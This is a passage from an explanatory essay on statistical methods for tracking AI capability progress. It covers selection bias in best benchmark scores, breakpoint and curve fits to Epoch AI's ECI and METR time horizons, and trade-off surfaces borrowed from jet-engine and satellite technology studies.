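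Selection also makes the fit look better than it should. Records can only go up, so even an erratic series of releases produces a rising sequence of record-setters. The straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the 13 scores, but a line would account for much of the variation in any steadily growing list of records. The points lie about 1.2 from the line on average, less than the typical error of about 1.4 that Epoch AI's intervals imply, so it would be unwise to read anything into whether a single record-setter is above or below the line.

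### The best few models and high quantiles

An analyst can average the scores of the best n models released in each period instead of using only the top score, which reduces the effect of a single faulty score to 1/n. Another option is a high quantile, such as the 90th percentile of scores among a quarter's new models. The table shows both measures for the 101 models in Epoch AI's data from January 2025 to June 2026. The last row gives the slope of a least-squares line through the six quarterly values.

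| Quarter | New models | Best score | Average of best three | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 12 | 144.6 | 142.6 | 141.8 |
| Q2 2025 | 21 | 147.5 | 147.0 | 146.4 |
| Q3 2025 | 16 | 150.0 | 147.9 | 146.9 |
| Q4 2025 | 11 | 155.1 | 153.8 | 153.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 17 | 158.6 | 157.1 | 156.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 24 | 162.5 | 161.0 | 158.7 |
| Points per year | | 14.6 | 14.6 | 13.8 |

The quantile and the best score have similar slopes, but in the second quarter of 2026 the quantile is 3.8 points lower, which is about three months of progress. An analyst who fits a quantile should not describe the date when it reaches a given score as the date when the best model will.

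The average of the best three scores works well if the three models' errors are independent, but often they aren't. In the first quarter of 2026, all three models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex), and closely related models may share whatever strengths or faults make a benchmark misleading. Limiting each developer to one model would help, but the average would then include models further from the frontier.

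The quantile depends on how many weak models developers release. Without the five weakest models of the second quarter of 2026, the 90% quantile would have been 161.7 instead of 158.7. Releasing many small, cheap models can therefore flatten a quantile curve while the best models continue to improve. The method is most reliable when the mix of models stays roughly constant. With only 11 to 24 models per quarter, the 90% quantile is just the second- or third-best score, so it offers limited protection against errors in the highest scores.

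### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose ten models have exactly the same ability, and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, close to what Epoch AI's intervals imply for the newest models. The best score will be higher than the models' true ability unless all ten errors are negative, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

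For n such models, the chance that the largest error is below x is Φ(x/2)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over this distribution gives the expected error of the best score:

| Number of equally able models | Expected error of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 40 | 4.3 points |

If testers measured 10 such models one year and 40 the next, the best score would rise by 1.2 points on average even if no model improved. At 14 points a year, that is about a month of apparent progress.

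The effect on the real index is probably smaller. Most new models are so far behind the leader that a lucky error could not put them in front. The number of new models doubled from 12 in the first quarter of 2025 to 24 in the second quarter of 2026. Even if all of these models had been at the frontier, the expected error of the best score would have grown by only 0.6 points over those five quarters. That would be half a point a year, a small part of the 14.6 in the table above.

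Anyone fitting a curve to best scores has to separate real differences between models from measurement error. If developers make 40 serious attempts at a model instead of 10, the best one may truly be better, just as a larger country tends to have faster top sprinters. In that case the frontier has moved even though the typical model is no better.

The frontier takes the highest score across models, and each model's score can itself be the highest across several test settings. According to the news site Aigazine, the ECI now uses each model's strongest result across settings such as different reasoning modes. If so, a model tested in many settings has more chances of a lucky result than a model tested in one. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which the same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration.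 Some of that difference may reflect what the model can do under good conditions, and reporting the best setting is reasonable if the frontier is meant to show achieved performance. But all models should then be tested in a similar number of settings.

### Extreme-value models

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, treats the best score as a random quantity with a distribution of its own. Statisticians use it for floods and athletics records. Suppose that many independent results come from one fixed distribution. Under broad conditions, the distribution of their maximum approaches

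G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location of the maximum, s its spread, and ξ the shape of the upper tail. If ξ is negative, no result can exceed μ − s/ξ. This limit is why the method appeals to people who want to know how fast a human could ever run.

To follow a moving frontier, an analyst lets the location rise with time, for example μ = a + bt. The number of models can enter the equation too. When ξ is zero, taking the best of n models instead of one raises the location by s ln n, so the equation becomes

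μ = a + bt + s ln n

The slope b then measures progress with the number of models held constant. The extra term is useful only if the number of models varies independently of time. If releases grew at a steady percentage rate, ln n would be a straight line in time, and we could not tell from the data whether scores rose because there were more models or because models got better.

The theory also gives the number of records to expect from luck alone. If all models were equally able, with independent errors, the nth model would set a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records among 101 models would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 5.2, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The ECI data from January 2025 to June 2026 contain 14 records, counting from the first model in that period. This is strong evidence that the rising record is not only a product of repeated testing, although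 it does not show how much of the slope is real.

The assumptions behind the full model are hard to defend for AI. New AI models build on earlier ones, so they are not independent draws, and the distribution of ability shifts by several points each quarter. Estimating ξ also requires many maxima, and the table above has only six, so any ceiling calculated from them would be close to a guess.

Athletics and AI also differ in the data available. Lists of old athletics records often omit the runners who failed to break them. An extreme-value model can still use the years without a new record, because nobody beat the existing one in those years. AI analysts usually also have the scores that didn't set records, and discarding them wastes information.

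### Reducing the bias

The most direct remedy is to test the leading models again and use only the second score. If ten equally able models have scores with a standard error of 2 points, the winner's first score is 3.1 points too high on average. Its second score doesn't have this bias because it wasn't used to choose the winner. Averaging the two scores removes only half the bias.

The second test needs fresh questions as well as fresh attempts. If the model did well because it happened to know the answers, running the same questions again would repeat the error. The software should also stay the same for all models. In an analysis described by The Decoder, changing only the scaffold (the part of the harness that directs an agent and gives it tools) moved GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points. The same analysis found that hosting companies tend to serve new models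 worse than established models. Early scores may therefore be too low for models whose weights anyone can download and host, and a later increase could come from better hosting.

Shrinkage is a cheaper remedy, which moves each score towards the average of a comparable group:

adjusted score = m + w(y − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the group average, τ is the standard deviation of real ability within the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If τ and σ are both 2 points, w is one half, and a model that scores 164 in a group that averages 160 gets an adjusted score of 162. The larger the measurement error, the more the score moves toward the group average.

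The hard part is choosing which group to shrink scores towards. Shrinking a frontier model's score towards the average of all new models would understate its capabilities, because developers also release small models not meant to compete with it. Shrinking it towards the existing trend line would make the trend look more regular than the data are, and the adjusted scores could no longer be used to test that trend. A Bayesian index such as Barry's shrinks scores similarly, by an amount that depends on the ranges assumed at the start.

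An analyst can also hold the number of models fixed. Epoch AI did something close to this by using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaving out minor variants. It reached the same broad conclusions as when it used record-setting models.

One way to correct for the growing number of releases is to draw the same number of models at random from each quarter, take the best score, and average over all possible draws. With draws of 11 models, the size of the smallest quarter, this average rises from 144.4 in the first quarter of 2025 to 160.9 in the second quarter of 2026. The slope is 13.8 points a year, compared with 14.6 when all models are included. The correction may be too large, because the bigger quarters contain many small models and a random draw of 11 often misses the strongest ones. Even so, it changes the slope by less than a point a year,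 so the growing number of releases cannot explain most of the ECI's rise.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the slope

Each ECI score has an error, and resampling shows how much those errors matter for the slope. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Convert each model's 90% interval into a standard deviation by dividing its width by 3.29.
2. Draw a new score for each model from a normal distribution around its published score.
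3. Fit the line again and record the slope.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the slopes.

In the worked example, the standard deviations are 0.85 for o1, 1.15 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.80 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The fourth model, GPT-5, has none because the scale fixes its score at 150. The resulting 90% range is about 11.5 to 16.0 points a year. The range is narrower, about 12.8 to 15.6, with all 13 of Epoch AI's record-setters.

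These ranges assume that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for an index. If the ECI overestimates the difficulty of a new benchmark, it overrates every model that does well on it, so the newest models' scores all rise together. Epoch AI therefore refits the trend in 500 resampled versions of the whole index and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the slopes, so that the range reflects shared errors.

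Resampling the models shows how much the slope depends on which models happen to be in the data. Epoch AI did this in its earlier analysis of 149 models, of which 17 were on the frontier. It drew 149 models with replacement, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and rebuilt the frontier each time. It estimated a slope of 15.5 points a year since April 2024, with a 90% range of 13 to 18. Any given model is missing from about 37% of such samples. When a record-setter is missing, a weaker model takes its place, so a resampled frontier can fall below the original but never exceed it. The range is a useful check on the influence of individual models but an imperfect measure of the uncertainty in a maximum.

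Drawing new scores and then choosing the record-setters again increases the upward bias in the best scores, because the published scores already contain errors and the simulation adds a second set. If four equally able models have errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best published score is on average 2.1 points too high. After another draw with the same standard deviation, the best simulated score is on average 2.9 points too high. To avoid adding to the bias, an analyst can shrink the scores before simulating, or use the simulation only for the width of the range and centre the range on the original estimate.

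## Testing whether progress has changed speed

Analysts who fit a single straight line to the frontier assume that it has always moved at the same speed. To check this, they can fit a line that bends once and test whether it matches the record-setting models enough better to justify the extra complexity. Epoch AI found a bend in the ECI in April 2024, when progress went from about 8 points a year to about 15. There is fairly strong evidence that progress has been faster since 2024, but weaker evidence about when it sped up and whether it did so suddenly.

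### Fitting a line with a bend

The equation for a line with one bend is

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the breakpoint, the date when the slope may change. The last term is zero until then, so the slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, and the two parts meet without a jump. For any τ, ordinary least squares estimates a, b and c. The analyst repeats this for many dates and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

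Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the trend across its set of 149 models, released between December 2021 and December 2025. The dates all fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the period, since a bend near either end would depend on very few models. The table, calculated from the published scores, compares a straight line with three of the possible bends.

| Date of the bend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Sum of squared residuals |
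|---|---|---|---|
| No bend | 10.9 | 10.9 | 237 |
| 1 January 2024 | 7.7 | 14.9 | 151 |
| 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138 |
| 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 159 |

The best-fitting date is 8 April 2024, but the other two fit almost as well. When Epoch AI resampled the models and repeated the whole fit, the 90% range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The ranges were 6 to 11 points a year for the slope before the bend, 13 to 18 for the slope after it, and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. These ranges assume that there is a bend, because every resample was fitted with one.

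### Penalising the extra parameters

A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a smaller sum of squares proves nothing by itself. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n

RSS is the sum of squared residuals, n is the number of data points and k is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. The straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four: a, b, c and the date τ.

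With 17 record-setters, the bend lowers the first term of the BIC by about 9, while its two extra parameters add 2 ln 17, or 5.7. Epoch AI reports a BIC of 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the bent one, and converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now favour the bend by nearly 6 to 1. The Akaike information criterion, which adds only 2 per parameter, favours the bend by 13.5 to 1.

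Odds of 6 to 1 are moderate evidence, and they compare only two shapes. A smooth curve might have fit the data better than either, but Epoch AI did not test one in this analysis.

### Why the search exaggerates the evidence

The BIC counts the date as one ordinary parameter, but searching for it gives the bent line many chances to fit noise. If an analyst tests one date chosen in advance at the 5% level, a straight trend produces a false alarm 5% of the time. With ten independent dates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so testing 5,000 dates is equivalent to more than one independent test but far fewer than 5,000.

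To allow for the search, an analyst can simulate it:

1. Fit a straight line to the real data.
2. Generate many artificial datasets from that line, with the same release dates and the same amount of noise.
3. Search each one for its best breakpoint and record how much the bend improves the fit.
4. Count how often the improvement is as large as in the real data.

Epoch AI also resampled the real data, drawing 2,000 new sets of 17 from its record-setters with replacement, and the bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of them. This suggests that the result does not depend on one or two models, but it does not measure how often a straight trend would produce such a bend, because if noise caused the original bend, the resamples contain the same noise. Each resample also has only about 11 different models in it, but BIC is calculated as if there were 17, which biases the comparison towards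 the more complicated bent line.

Another solution is to choose the date of the bend for reasons outside the data. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. With the bend fixed at that date, the line has three parameters and a BIC of 46.5, slightly better than the 47.0 from the search. But this test isn't fully independent of the data either, since analysts single out that date partly because they know how well those models scored.

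### Detecting an acceleration in simulated data

Ho and colleagues test their method on artificial data, where they know the right answer. In their main example, the ability of new models rises steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while benchmarks become harder at a constant rate. Each model is scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimate the abilities from the scores alone, fit a bent line to the frontier and report an acceleration if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set factor.

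With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

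The method also often detected accelerations that did not exist. On data with a constant trend, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If one in five of the periods an analyst checks contains a real acceleration and the method catches all of them, it would raise 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones per 100 periods. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

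Two to three months is probably optimistic for real data. Speeding up from 8 to 15 ECI points a year adds less than 2 extra points in three months, which is about the error in a single new model's score.

On the real benchmark data, Ho and colleagues' method also placed the bend in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times. This was just below their threshold of two, so it did not count as a detection. Their result does not independently confirm Epoch AI's, because both use the same kind of index and much of the same data.

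### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizon also appears to have grown faster recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time for three periods, with confidence intervals for some. The last column shows the newer figures as growth per year.

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
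| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The three measurements overlap because all three rows include the models released since 2024. If growth sped up at some point, a fit that starts in 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones, and fits that start later leave out more of the slow years. Either a sudden or a gradual speedup would produce this pattern.

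Short periods also give much less certain slopes. If n models are spread evenly over T years and each has an error with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is about

σ√12 / (T√n)

Halving the period usually also halves the number of models, which makes the standard error of the trend's slope 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as large. METR gives no uncertainty interval for the trend since 2024. Its newer suite has results for only 14 models over the whole period, 11 of them state of the art.

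METR's change of task suite shows that the shorter trends are fragile. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The two fits also use somewhat different models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three models from before 2023.

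The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's data show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. In METR's January table, the ranges for GPT-5 (117 to 480 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes) overlap heavily, but the overlap exaggerates the uncertainty about which model is better. Both models attempted largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy suite raises both horizons together.

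The starting date matters just as much for the ECI. In the data behind Epoch AI's April 2024 bend, the frontier rose by 9.9 points a year from DeepMind's Gopher (December 2021) to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024). The rate to the same endpoint is 4.2 points a year from GPT-3.5 (March 2022) and 1.4 from GPT-4 (March 2023). Gopher's score is also imprecise, with a 90% range of 82 to 110. The pace before 2024 is therefore much less certain than the pace since, which makes any claim that progress "doubled" uncertain too.

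### Comparing bends with curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared a wider range of trend shapes on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2. WeirdML gives models unusual machine-learning problems. They have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools.

Three of the eight candidates were a single straight line, a line with a bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were curves that steepen at different rates. The steepest, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

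Epoch AI judged the candidates by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each one to the models released up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. Under this test, a complicated curve does not score better for fitting the noise in past data. However, the researchers already knew that reasoning models had done well when they drew up the list of candidates, so the test was not blind.

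Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of separate lines, in which reasoning models start from a higher level and then improve two to three times as fast, fit best across these three. But several of the steepening curves fit about as well on each measure, so the shape of the acceleration remains uncertain.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML index best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not aimed their recent training at problems like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a test on it could easily miss a change of speed. The result is a reason to doubt that progress accelerated everywhere, but it is not strong evidence that it didn't.

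*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong post, reached a similar conclusion from the results on METR's individual tasks. It fitted four shapes to the Time Horizon 1.1 data: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, two curves that can steepen and one that levels off. All four predicted success and failure about equally well, with almost identical Brier scores (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome), but their forecasts were very different. Adding METR's older models produced a visible kink that the smooth curves did not fit well. The post did not test a line with a bend, so it is unclear whether one would have done better.

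### What could explain the faster trend

Reasoning models may have raised the frontier once without changing how fast it rises. On the day o1-mini came out, Epoch AI's line through the record-setting reasoning models was nearly 5 points above its line through the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models (137.3 versus 132.6).

But a jump cannot explain the later scores. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year. At that pace, the frontier would have risen from 137.3 to about 148 by June 2026, or to about 151 at the 8 points a year of the earlier analysis, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

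The jump helps explain why the best breakpoint comes five months before the first reasoning model. The fitted line can bend but not jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the higher level in time. If we extend the line for reasoning models backwards, it meets the line for other models in early February 2024, before any reasoning models existed. An April breakpoint is therefore compatible with a change in September. Epoch AI estimates that the corresponding bend in METR's time horizon came in October 2024, with a smaller speed-up of 40%.

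**A lasting faster trend.** The ECI record has risen at a nearly constant pace since September 2024, with gains of 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Fable 5. A single steady pace is the simplest description of these data, but they don't show how long it will last.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, also on LessWrong, argues that the faster pace is temporary. Developers have been rapidly increasing the computation they spend on reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success). They can do this without greatly increasing their total computation only while reinforcement learning is a small share of it. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling every seven months. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at the seven-month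 pace.

Progress may have been speeding up gradually all along, for example because AI increasingly helps with AI research. The nearly equal rates before and after GPT-5 are only weak evidence against this. If we start from o1 instead of o1-mini, the earlier rate falls to 11.5 points a year and progress appears to be still accelerating. Gradual acceleration is also hard to detect over a short period. If the pace increased by 3 points a year every year, the frontier would be only 1.5 points higher after one year than at a constant pace, and 6 points higher after two.

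Some measurement errors exaggerate the recent growth in METR's time horizons. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), the penalty METR removed in March 2026 had tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which steepened the trend. The doubling times in the table above predate that correction.

These errors are too small to explain the whole acceleration. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about 8.2 times in two years. Cutting the final horizon by 20%, the most that the correction changed any recent model's horizon, removes 0.3 doublings and lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days. Cutting it by 60%, the largest overestimate from noisy task lengths that METR cannot rule out, lengthens the doubling time to about 106 days, which is still far below 196.

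A bias shared by the ECI and the time horizon is harder to rule out, because both rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Automatic checking also makes these fields suitable for reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other fields. In that case, the acceleration on the tests would be real, but the agreement between the two measures would not show that progress had sped up across fields.

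AI capabilities most likely jumped and then improved faster than before, at least on tasks with checkable answers. It is still unclear whether the trend is straight or gently curved.

### What later data would show

A return to the old pace should be visible on the ECI within about half a year. If the frontier had slowed to 6 points a year in June 2026, it would have been at about 163.4 in early September and would reach 165.4 on 1 January 2027, just below Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-setter on that date. GPT-6 Astra's reported score of 166 in September is closer to the 165.3 expected at the faster pace than to 163.4, but the score has an error of about 2 points, so it is only weak evidence against a slowdown. METR's existing suite can't show whether progress has slowed, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

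Telling a gradual curve from a straight line will take longer. If progress is still accelerating, new record-setters should land above the line increasingly often and by growing amounts. Analysts should fit the line now and keep it fixed when comparing later models with it, because refitting it after every release would move it toward the new models and hide any acceleration.

To find out how general the acceleration is, researchers need new tests in fields where software can't easily check the answers, and they need to run both current models and models from 2023 and early 2024 on those tests. METR's November 2026 results include more open-ended tasks, but researchers can't detect a change of speed from new models' scores alone. Some of the older models are no longer available, so this comparison may already be impossible for part of the period.

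## Fitting a surface by regression or ellipsoid

A curve of best scores needs a single number for each system. When several attributes matter, an analyst can instead fit a trade-off surface, either by regression, as Alexander and Nelson did, or as a plane or ellipsoid, as Dodson did. Neither method appears to have a published application to AI models, but it is possible to sketch one and see what problems would arise.

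### Predicting the date from the attributes

Most trend lines predict performance from the date. Alexander and Nelson did the reverse, and their best equation for the 47 American turbine engines was

Tech = −1187.5 + 156 ln Temp + 18.8 ln Thrust − 26.5 ln Weight − 20.6 ln SFC + 11.7 ln Q + 13.0 Prop

Tech is the date of the qualification test, in quarters after the third quarter of 1942. Temp is the turbine inlet temperature in degrees Rankine (Fahrenheit-sized degrees counted from absolute zero). Thrust and weight are in pounds. SFC is specific fuel consumption, the fuel burned per hour for each pound of thrust. Q is the maximum dynamic pressure in pounds per square foot. Prop is 1 for turboprop and turboshaft engines and 0 for others.

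The equation gives 47 quarters for an imaginary jet engine with an inlet temperature of 2,000 degrees, 10,000 pounds of thrust, a weight of 2,500 pounds, an SFC of 0.9 and a Q of 1,000. The expected date for such an engine is therefore the second quarter of 1954.

The coefficients convert an improvement in one attribute into time, assuming all the others stay the same. Raising the inlet temperature by 10% moves an engine's predicted date back by 156 × ln 1.1, or about 15 quarters, which is nearly four years. Making the engine 10% lighter adds only 2.8 quarters, or about eight months.

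Fixing the date turns the equation into a trade-off surface. If an engine is 10% heavier, for example, it needs about 14% more thrust to keep the same date. The surface moves over time but keeps its shape. Alexander and Nelson tested this by fitting the earlier and later halves of their sample separately, and found little difference between the two fits.

Equations that included turbine inlet temperature fitted better than those with only performance attributes, even though an engine's user cares about thrust and fuel, not about how hot the turbine runs. Alexander and Nelson suggest that temperature stands in for many smaller improvements they had not measured, since the materials that allowed hotter turbines were also useful elsewhere in the engine.

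### What the engine equation showed

The equation accounts for 90.3% of the variation in dates. Alexander and Nelson used it to compare groups of engines. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney had their two-year lead even though they faced the same trade-offs as their American competitors. On average, General Electric's engines were ahead of the trend for all 47 engines, Pratt & Whitney's were on it, and the other companies' were behind it.

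Alexander and Nelson examined ten engines that were later upgraded to produce more power, typically 30% to 50% more. Nine of them fell behind the trend, as their technology index rose by less than one year for each year that passed. This was probably because much of the original design was already fixed. The exception was a major redesign that proved troublesome and costly.

For comparison, they fitted a separate equation to 28 Soviet engines. Its temperature coefficient is 273, compared with 156 in the American equation, so a 10% rise in temperature corresponds to 6.5 years of Soviet progress but only 3.7 years of American progress. Soviet designers had concentrated on the front of the engine and put a transonic compressor into production before the Americans, who had concentrated on hotter turbines. Even so, the two equations give the same timing for the end of the early Soviet lead, which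 makes that finding more credible.

The same method has since been used on other equipment, including jet fighters, by Bongers and Torres (2014), in *Measuring technological trends*.

### Residuals and the average surface

An engine's residual is its predicted date from the equation minus the date it actually passed its test. If the imaginary engine due in the second quarter of 1954 had passed in the first quarter of 1952, its residual would be +9 quarters, and Alexander and Nelson would call it "ahead of its time". But the equation's standard error is 9.6 quarters, and about a third of engines should miss their predicted date by more than that, so a nine-quarter lead is unremarkable for a single engine. The average lead across a company's many engines is more informative.

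The surface is an average, so the best engines can lie far beyond it. If the residuals are normally distributed, the largest of 47 will be about 21 quarters on average, which puts the most advanced engine about five years ahead of the surface. An analyst could move the surface outward until no engine lies beyond it, but its position would then depend on a single engine.

A regression that predicts dates also tends to make the newest engines look older than they are and the oldest look newer, because its predictions are less spread out than the actual dates. In the sample used for the fit, the predicted date rises by only R² years, on average, for each year of actual time. With an R² of 0.903, an engine from ten years after the average date gets a predicted date only about nine years after it. Comparing residuals between engines of about the same age is therefore safer.

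### Dodson's plane and ellipsoid

Dodson's surfaces do not include date as a variable. They describe a group of systems from one period, and later systems can be compared with it. According to Greer, Dodson and Graver wanted attributes that are influenced by engineers' decisions, increase with technical difficulty, and are usually known early in a project.

For missile propulsion, Dodson used seven systems completed between 1951 and 1955 and obtained the plane

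X₁/245.9 + X₂/13.2 + X₃/117.7 + X₄/5.37 = 1

X₁ is specific impulse in seconds (a measure of how efficiently a rocket uses propellant), X₂ is the propellant's share of the motor's weight, X₃ is the length of the motor case divided by its diameter, and X₄ is 1 divided by the burn time in seconds.

Every motor for which the left side equals 1 has the same state of the art. A designer who gives up 10 seconds of specific impulse can stay on the plane by making the case 4.8 diameters longer, and this trade-off is the same everywhere on the plane. If the left side is above 1, the motor is beyond the 1951–55 surface. For example, a motor with a specific impulse of 220 seconds, 90% propellant, a length of 10 diameters and a burn time of 4 seconds scores 1.09. Dodson found that motors from 1957 to 1961 lay increasingly far above the surface, as they should if the score measures progress. However,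 seven motors are very few for estimating four constants.

An ellipsoid allows the exchange rate to vary. With two attributes it is an ellipse:

x²/a² + y²/b² = 1

Suppose a and b are both 100. A system at x = 60 can have y = 80. Raising x from 60 to 70 lowers y by 9, while raising it from 80 to 90 lowers y by 16. Each further gain in one attribute requires a larger loss in the other, as often happens in engineering.

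Moving along the ellipse changes the design without advancing the state of the art. The proportional distance from the origin, √(x²/a² + y²/b²), measures the advance. A system at x = 72 and y = 96 has a distance of 1.2, so it is 20% beyond the ellipse.

Dodson recommended the ellipsoid only when every attribute has a finite upper limit, and the plane otherwise. By that rule, an ellipsoid could suit AI benchmark percentages, which cannot exceed 100%, but not time horizons or log-odds, which have no upper limit.

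### Greer's satellites

Greer used the ellipsoid to measure the technology of 18 satellites, first launched between 1966 and 1986. The US Air Force supplied data on 85 properties, far too many for 18 satellites. Engineers reduced these to 18 variables, and Greer kept 11 of them. He then used factor analysis, which combines correlated variables into a smaller number of scores. Four factors accounted for 81.7% of the variation in the 11 variables. They described the satellite's mission, the motor that puts it into its final orbit, its electrical power and its environment.

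Greer fitted one ellipsoid to all 18 satellites, so a distance of 1 represents average technology for the whole period. Satellites launched from 1966 to 1974 averaged 0.715, those from 1975 to 1977 averaged 0.751, and those from 1978 to 1983 averaged 1.179. He also fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the distance and found that the distance rose by about 4.5% a year.

That growth rate depends partly on an arbitrary constant. Factor scores are centred on zero and many are negative, so Greer added 3 to each score before fitting the ellipsoid. A satellite one unit above average on all four factors is then 4/3 as far from the origin as an average one, or 33% more advanced. If he had added 5, it would be 6/5 as far, or 20% more advanced.

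Development times provide better evidence that the distances measure something real. For 14 satellites, Greer split the change from the nearest earlier satellite into "advance", the increase in distance from the origin, and "redesign", the sideways movement along the surface. An advance of 0.1 was associated with about 22 more months of development, whereas redesign had no statistically significant effect. The sample is small, but the check is partly independent because the ellipsoid was fitted without using development times.

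### Weights chosen by experts

A scoring model leaves out the fitting and lets experts decide how much each attribute matters. The basic version, from Gordon and Munson, is

S = K₁V₁ + K₂V₂ + … + KₙVₙ

V is an attribute's value as a fraction of the highest in the data, and K is the attribute's weight. They also proposed a version that multiplies the weighted sum by an essential attribute, so a product without that attribute scores zero whatever its other attributes.

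For computers, Gordon and Munson chose weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for calculations per dollar and 0.2 for memory. When they later estimated the weights statistically, along with an S-shaped curve over time, they got 0.14, 0.38 and 0.49. The table applies both sets to two imaginary computers.

| Computer | Speed | Calculations per dollar | Memory | Experts' weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
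| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Computer A is ahead with the experts' weights and far behind with the estimated ones. Expert weights work even with very few systems, and they can reflect what users value. But the resulting score is only as good as the experts' judgement, and it changes retrospectively. If a new computer doubles the record for memory, the memory value of every older computer halves.

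### A regression for AI models

An AI version of Alexander and Nelson's equation could be

release date = a + b₁ ln(time horizon) + b₂ ln(price) + b₃ log-odds(GPQA Diamond) + b₄ log-odds(FrontierMath)

GPQA Diamond is a test of graduate-level science questions. The price coefficient should be negative, like the one for engine weight, and the others should be positive. If the horizon were the only attribute and doubled every four months, b₁ would be 4 / ln 2, or about 5.8 months. With the benchmarks included, b₁ would be smaller, because they would account for part of the same progress.

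Including price would let the equation handle small models properly. Developers often release a large model and a cheaper, weaker one on the same day. A good equation should give both about the same date, so these pairs are a simple test of whether it captures the trade-off between price and capability.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the closest published work, instead makes price the dependent variable. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Its main index of quality-adjusted prices falls by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, or about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%), so the price of a given capability halves in about 1.4 years. Leaving out six anchors of the capability scale because of possible contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it lowered the annual rate by 0.40 to 0.51 under two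 of the treatments of measurement error. A surface fitted to AI models could likewise rank them reliably and still be badly wrong about the speed of progress.

The regression's tendency to predict dates that are too early for new systems would also be stronger for AI than for turbine engines. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed scores on twelve benchmarks and found that the main factor behind them has an R² of 0.505 with release date. Predicting dates from that factor alone would place a model released one year after the average date only about six months after it. Using several attributes would raise the R², but probably not to the 0.903 of the turbine engines, which cover almost 30 years of progress.

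### Correlated benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. The average correlation between the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's data is 0.79, and a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores. This makes it hard to use regression to attribute a later date to a particular benchmark.

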